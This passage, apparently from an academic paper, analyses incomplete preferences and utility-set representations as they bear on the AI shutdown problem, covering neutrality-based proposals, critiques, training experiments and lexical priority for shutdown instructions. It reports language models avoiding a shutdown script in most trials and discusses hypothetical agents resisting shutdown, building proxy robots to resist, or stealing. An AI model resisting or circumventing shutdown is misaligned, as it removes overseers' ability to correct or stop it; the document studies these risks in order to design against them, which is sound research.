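The analyst starts from the AI system's preferences. If these are reflexive and transitive and satisfy independence and continuity, the theorem of Dubra and colleagues guarantees that some set of utility functions matches them. The analyst still has to show that a particular system has stable preferences that obey these axioms. Cailloux and Destercke (2018), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, review reasons for not assuming that people's or artificial agents' preferences are complete.

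To say what the set stands for, we must first decide which outcomes count as the same. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown and kept answering between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4. If shutdown is the same outcome in both versions, GPT-5 reversed its preference, and no set of functions describes it. If being shut down after a request is a different outcome from being shut down without one, its preferences may have been stable throughout. Thorstad prefers the second description, and compares such a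 system to a dog that prefers to eat what it has found but prefers to drop it once told to.

A finite record of choices can reveal violations of transitivity or independence, but never of continuity. Finitely many judgements always generate a closed cone, so any finite record that is consistent with the other axioms fits some continuous preferences. Continuity is therefore an idealisation that the analyst adds.

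The designer works in the other direction, writing down a set of utility functions and letting unanimity define the preferences. Section 3 showed that such preferences satisfy every axiom automatically, so satisfying them is no evidence that the system is rational or cares about anything. The designer has to show that the set contains the right functions and that the trained system acts on them, including when the functions disagree and the preferences don't settle what to do (section 7). Starting from a set also rules out preferences that violate independence or continuity, which matters for the shutdown proposals below.

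### Uncertainty about one true utility

Suppose a user places a definite value x on middle, and an assistant doesn't know what it is. If the assistant gives each candidate function u a probability π(u), it scores a lottery p by

Σ π(u)·E_p[u] = E_p[ū], where ū = Σ π(u)·u.

The weighted average ū is a single utility function, so the assistant can rank every pair of lotteries. If x is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, middle scores 0.5, which is better than the 48% lottery and worse than the 52% lottery. The gaps have vanished. (The average makes sense only if the functions share a scale, which the preferences alone don't fix, as section 4 showed.)

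An uncertain assistant also has something to learn, so the uncertain robot in section 9 could do better by asking the person than by acting. If x is unsettled, there is no hidden answer to ask for, although further reflection might settle it.

Gaps return if the assistant doesn't have definite probabilities. If its probability for x = 0.7 could be anything from 0.25 to 0.75, the expected value of middle runs from 0.4 to 0.6, so the assistant can't rank middle against the 50% lottery. But these gaps come from unsettled beliefs, like those in section 6, and evidence about the user could close them.

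A designer who lists hypotheses about a user and then applies unanimity discards information about how likely each hypothesis is. A valuation with a 1% chance of being correct could block a ranking as easily as one with a 99% chance.

### Several people

The functions in a set may instead belong to different people, each of whom may have gaps in their preferences. Danan and colleagues allow for these gaps because people may be undecided, or because an observer may have only partly identified their complete preferences. In the second case, some of the set's width represents the observer's ignorance, and asking more questions would reduce it.

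Harsanyi's theorem, which section 3 described, gives each person one utility function and society a weighted sum of them. In the generalisation by Danan and colleagues, person i has a set Uᵢ and society has a set U₀. Society must adopt every weak preference that everyone shares. Provided that the closedness condition from section 3 holds, society does so exactly when each function in U₀ has the form

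u₀ = θ₁u₁ + θ₂u₂ + … + θₙuₙ + γ,

where each uᵢ comes from Uᵢ, no weight θᵢ is negative, and γ is a constant. Society therefore chooses both how much weight each person gets and which of that person's functions to use, and it can choose differently for each function in its own set. The closedness condition holds whenever some switch lies inside everyone's preference cone and not merely on its edge. The switch from worst to best is an example if everyone values middle at somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7.

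In section 4's example, x ran from 0.3 to 0.4 for Ann and from 0.6 to 0.7 for Bob. Society used the single value 0.5, so its preferences were complete. If society adopted only the preferences Ann and Bob share, x would run from 0.3 to 0.7, a range four times as wide as either person's. Social preferences can thus be more or less complete than those of the individuals.

A designer cannot always choose the weights and the utility functions separately. Danan and colleagues describe a society whose set runs between two functions. One gives the first person three quarters of the weight, the other gives that person a quarter, and each uses a different function for the second person. Swapping the weights between them produces functions outside society's set.

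Suppose society only has to be indifferent when everyone is indifferent. Danan and colleagues show that one of society's functions may then combine two functions from the same person, one with a positive weight and the other with a negative weight. In their example with four outcomes, society's function is u₁ + 2uₐ − u_b, where uₐ and u_b both belong to the second person, and no combination of one function from each person gives the same result. So an assistant that only respects shared indifference could count some of a person's satisfaction against an option. Requiring it to adopt shared preferences rules this out.

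The theorem concerns lotteries with known chances. If people also disagree about probabilities, the difficulties from section 6 return.

When the functions belong to several people, a gap in the assistant's preferences may be a disagreement between people who are each quite certain of their own values. They can resolve it by voting, bargaining or agreeing on weights, but more evidence about their values would not help. Requiring unanimity also gives each person a great deal of power, because if one person ranks the best and worst outcomes opposite to everyone else, the assistant can't rank even those two.

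### Is an undecided system a committee?

The system's own preferences are incomplete if the functions are neither hypotheses nor other people's values. John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* models such a system as a committee in which each member has one utility function and can veto any change.

The theorems support part of this picture. If the axioms hold, some set of functions matches the system's preferences, and one can call these functions committee members. But a committee of two can have the same preferences as a committee of a hundred (section 4), so the preferences don't determine who the members are, and gaps in them are no evidence that the system has parts with goals of their own. The theorems don't imply the veto either. The representation leaves middle and the 50% lottery unranked, but it doesn't imply that the system keeps whichever it already has.

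Wentworth and Lorell later argued that the members would trade with one another until the gaps closed. Suppose a committee has two members, with x = 0.3 and x = 0.7, and will receive one of two offers with equal probability. One offer lets it exchange the 45% lottery it holds for middle, and the other lets it exchange middle, which it holds in that case, for the 55% lottery. The first member would veto the exchange for middle, and the second would veto the exchange for the 55% lottery. The table gives scores for five plans the committee could adopt before it knows which offer will come.

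| Plan | Score | x = 0.3 | x = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse either offer | 0.5x + 0.225 | 0.375 | 0.575 |
| Toss a coin when the offer comes | 0.5x + 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Accept either offer | 0.5x + 0.275 | 0.425 | 0.625 |
| Always end with middle | x | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Always end with a lottery | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both members do better by agreeing to accept either offer than by keeping their vetoes. Each accepts a loss of 0.15 in one case in return for a gain of 0.25 in the other. Tossing a coin when the offer comes is also worse for both than accepting.

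The argument doesn't depend on members who bargain. Any agent that satisfies independence and has this set strictly prefers accepting either offer to refusing both, because the difference is 0.05 for every x. Section 7's result about convex menus generalises the point. If the agent can randomise among plans, any plan to which it prefers no other is best for some x from 0.3 to 0.7, and uses that same x for every offer with a positive probability. An agent that knows the possible offers and their probabilities, and can commit to a plan, will therefore act as if it had settled on one value of middle.

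This is good support for the trading argument, but it doesn't determine the value. The last three plans in the table are all permissible, and they correspond to x near 0.5, above 0.55 and below 0.45. A committee's choice among them would depend on its members' bargaining power, and the preferences contain no information about that. Committing to a plan also doesn't change the agent's preferences, and an offer it never foresaw can still fall in a gap. The argument also requires independence, which Lederman rejects when the final outcomes are hard to compare, as Mira's are in section 8.

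### Gaps about when shutdown comes

Some researchers want to create gaps in AI systems' preferences deliberately, so that the systems won't resist shutdown. *The Shutdown Problem* presents incomplete preferences as a way to keep agents both useful and possible to shut down, and *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) develops the idea. An agent that prefers staying on has a reason to stop people from pressing the shutdown button, and an agent that prefers being off has a reason to get the button pressed. Thornley therefore proposes training agents to have no preference about when they are shut down.

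A trajectory is everything that happens up to shutdown. For an agent that cares only about paperclips, (1, 2) is the trajectory in which it makes one paperclip at the first step, two at the second, and is then shut down. Thornley's condition, Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), requires the agent to have preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories but none between trajectories of different lengths. Indifference between trajectories of different lengths would rule out those same-length preferences. If the agent were indifferent between (1) and (0, 0) and between (2) and (0, 0), transitivity would make it indifferent between one paperclip and two.

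A set of utility functions can produce these gaps. Let each function add up the paperclips, and add some number b to every trajectory of length two. If the set contains a function for every b, positive or negative, the agent can't rank any trajectory of length one against any of length two. But that doesn't stop it from resisting shutdown. Consider an example from Thornley:

- Allow gives (1) with probability 0.9 and (1, 2) with probability 0.1.
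- Resist gives (0) with probability 0.1 and (0, 2) with probability 0.9.

Resisting gives up a paperclip at the first step but makes a longer trajectory much more likely. Allow scores 1.2 + 0.1b and Resist scores 1.8 + 0.9b, so Resist is better whenever b is above −0.75. The agent can't rank the two, so if it chooses at random between unranked options, it will sometimes resist. Following a plan of the kind in the last section would be no safer, because the agent would then act on a single value of b and so have a definite preference about shutdown.

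Any other set that satisfies POST has the same problem, at least if each function gives every paperclip equal value in trajectories of the same length. The agent can't rank 100 paperclips in one step, (100), against none in two, (0, 0), so some function scores (0, 0) above (100) and therefore Resist above Allow.

Thornley avoids this by adding the principle that an agent with no preference between several results should prefer not to give anything up to change their probabilities. For example, someone with no preference between the ice cream flavours on a prize wheel shouldn't bribe the seller to bias the wheel. Together with some further conditions, this gives what Thornley calls Neutrality, which says that the agent chooses one lottery over another if it is at least as good given each possible trajectory length and better given at least one, provided both lotteries could result in the same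 lengths. Suppose that if shutdown comes after one step, Allow yields one paperclip and Resist none, and if it comes after two, Allow yields three and Resist two. The agent then chooses Allow. Since resisting nearly always uses up resources, Thornley concludes that a neutral agent will almost never resist.

### Why no set represents a neutral agent

Neutrality conflicts with independence, as Thornley shows with the following lotteries.

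- X gives (1) with probability 0.8 and (1, 5) with probability 0.2.
- Y gives (1) with probability 0.2 and (0, 5) with probability 0.8.
- Z gives (1, 0) for certain.

The agent prefers X to Y, because the two tie given the shorter length and X yields six paperclips rather than five given the longer one. Suppose we mix each lottery with Z by a coin toss. Given the longer length, the mixture of X and Z averages 1.83 paperclips and the mixture of Y and Z averages 2.78, so the agent prefers the mixture with Y.

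No utility function can respect both preferences, since any function that gives X a higher expected utility than Y also gives the mixture with X a higher expected utility than the mixture with Y. A neutral agent therefore doesn't even have an Aumann utility. The gaps are in the agent's own preferences, but they don't arise from a set of utility functions that rank the options differently.

Neutrality is silent when one lottery is better given a short trajectory and another is better given a long one. Thornley extends it to a rule called Neutrality+. For each length l, the agent's preferences between lotteries that can only result in that length satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, which gives a utility function u_l. Between lotteries that could result in the same lengths, the agent then chooses the one with the highest

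Σ_l u_l(p given l).

The sum leaves out the probability of each length, so the agent acts as though it could not affect those probabilities. Adding the functions requires a common scale, which Thornley supplies by training the agent to be indifferent between particular pairs of lotteries. This scale plays the role of the weights in section 4, and here the designer chooses it on purpose.

The rule lets an agent invest. Suppose one option earns $1 now and nothing later, while another earns nothing now and $3 later if the agent is still running. The first scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. It does so for any nonzero chance of still running, however small, but prefers the $1 if that chance is zero. This reversal at the limit violates the closed-set condition, so Neutrality+ fails continuity as well as independence.

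Thornley also argues that a competent agent never gives any trajectory length a probability of exactly zero. All its choices outside training would then be between lotteries with the same possible lengths, and Neutrality+ ranks all of these. The gaps in its preferences would matter in training, where the agent learns from them to ignore the chances of shutdown, but it would never face one once deployed.

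### What neutrality costs

An agent that ignores the effect of its actions on shutdown can be reckless. Thornley describes one that can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and a further $100 if it is still running at the next step. It has a 99% chance of still running if it works and a 1% chance if it steals, so the expected total is $100 for working and $3 for stealing. The neutral agent steals, because stealing earns a dollar more whether or not it is then shut down. Thornley replies that people can shut this agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing.

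Thorstad objects that neutral agents perform worse. In a gridworld, a small grid of squares on which an agent collects coins, pressing a button might extend the game from two steps to five and bring more coins within reach. A neutral agent presses it only some of the time, and its loss grows without limit as the value of the extra coins increases. The loss is real, but the proposal is meant to prevent an agent from extending its own operation whenever that seems worthwhile. The loss matters less if people could often grant the extension themselves.

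Thorstad also doubts that the gaps are necessary. Thornley's argument that ordinary agents will interfere with the shutdown button assumes that they don't care about the interference itself. An agent that cares about human preferences might treat a request to shut down as evidence that continuing would be harmful, or might dislike disobeying. Whether future systems will care in this way is an empirical question, which Thorstad thinks a defence of the shutdown worry has to address.

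Neutral agents may still make commitments that affect their shutdown. In another of Thornley's examples, a coin toss will tell an agent whether it could earn a further $3 by running for longer. Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf only if the $3 is available. The robot raises the agent's chance of earning the $3 from 10% to 40%, and it leaves the chance of a long trajectory with no further earnings at 50%. The better-paid trajectories then make up a larger share of the long ones, so the agent's expected earnings given a long trajectory rise from $2.50 to $3.33. Its expected earnings given a short trajectory don't change, so it builds the robot if this is free, but not if it costs $1. Thornley expects such commitments to be costly and, where they are cheap, to be easy for people to notice.

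### Training agents to be neutral

One advantage of the proposal is that researchers can test it. Thornley and colleagues trained simple agents in gridworlds (*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*), and Cullen, Garland and colleagues extended the method to larger neural networks and a language model (*Towards Shutdownable Agents*, 2026). They define an agent as preferring one option if it always chooses it, and as lacking a preference if it chooses at random.

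Their agents play the same gridworld many times without remembering earlier rounds. In round i, the reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i−1)/k) · c/m,

where a is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same trajectory length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could collect in a trajectory of that length. Cullen and colleagues set λ to 0.9. With two lengths, an agent that repeats its first choice in the second round has its reward multiplied by about 0.95, and one that switches has it multiplied by about 1.05. Since the agent can't remember what it chose, it does best by choosing each length half the time and then collecting as much as it can.

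Cullen and colleagues tested the trained agents on unseen gridworlds. They measured neutrality by the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 1 when it chooses each of two lengths half the time. Agents trained with two standard algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77, and the language model scored 0.96. An agent that chooses one length about 79% of the time would score 0.75. The gridworld agents also collected an 11% and 18% larger share of the coins available for their chosen length than agents with an ordinary reward. That measure doesn't count coins an agent misses by choosing the shorter length, which is the loss that Thorstad describes.

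A summary of the work, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, reports a test closer to the proposal's purpose, in which language models could pay to influence when shutdown occurred. Training reduced their average probability of paying from 0.62 to 0.30 for a Qwen model and from 0.42 to 0.23 for a Llama model. This is encouraging, but a neutral agent would never pay, and these models still did so in roughly a quarter of cases. Choosing at random between lengths in training had only partly produced the behaviour that should follow from it in theory.

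### Putting the shutdown instruction first

Benavoli and colleagues propose giving up continuity instead. They assume that a person's preferences about shutdown are independent of their preferences about the task, so the two utilities add. A robot with a fixed preference for being on or off would then favor the same state whatever the person asked. The value of shutting down must therefore be positive only when the person has asked for it.

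A robot that places only a finite value on obeying a shutdown instruction may still gamble on disobeying it. Suppose obeying is worth 100 and the task is worth at most 1. The robot would accept a 0.5% risk of disobeying, which lowers its expected value by 0.5, to raise the value of the task from 0 to 1. Benavoli and colleagues therefore give the shutdown instruction lexical priority, so the robot compares options by obedience first and by the task only when they tie. They suggest that the same structure could rank a developer's instructions above a user's.

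Such a robot can satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence. It violates continuity in the same way as section 1's agent, who cares first about avoiding worst. The robot prefers obeying with the best result for the task to obeying with the worst, and it prefers obeying with the worst to any option with a chance of disobedience, however small. Hausner and Wendel's lists of expected utilities represent these preferences, and no set of ordinary utility functions does. In this paper, only the person has incomplete preferences. If the robot adopted the person's incomplete preferences about the task, representing its preferences would require a set of lexicographic rankings, as in section 5.

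| Axiom | A designer's set of functions | Neutrality+ | Shutdown instruction first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Completeness | Only if the functions all agree | Only between lotteries that could result in the same lengths | Yes, if preferences about the task are complete |
| Independence | Yes | Within one length, but not in general | Yes |
| Continuity | Yes | Within one length, but not in general | No |
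| Representation | Expected multi-utility | One utility function for each length | A list of expected utilities |

Lexical priority has its own drawback when the robot is uncertain. If it compares options by the probability of obeying, it will prefer a 99.91% chance of obeying with the worst result for the task to a 99.9% chance with the best. Since exact ties between probabilities are rare, the task would hardly ever affect its choice. The designer can avoid this by ranking acts according to whether they are themselves acts of disobedience. Most acts then tie, and the robot can choose between them by their results for the task. But the designer must then decide whether an act that merely makes later shutdown less likely, such as building another robot that will resist on the first one's behalf, counts as disobedience.
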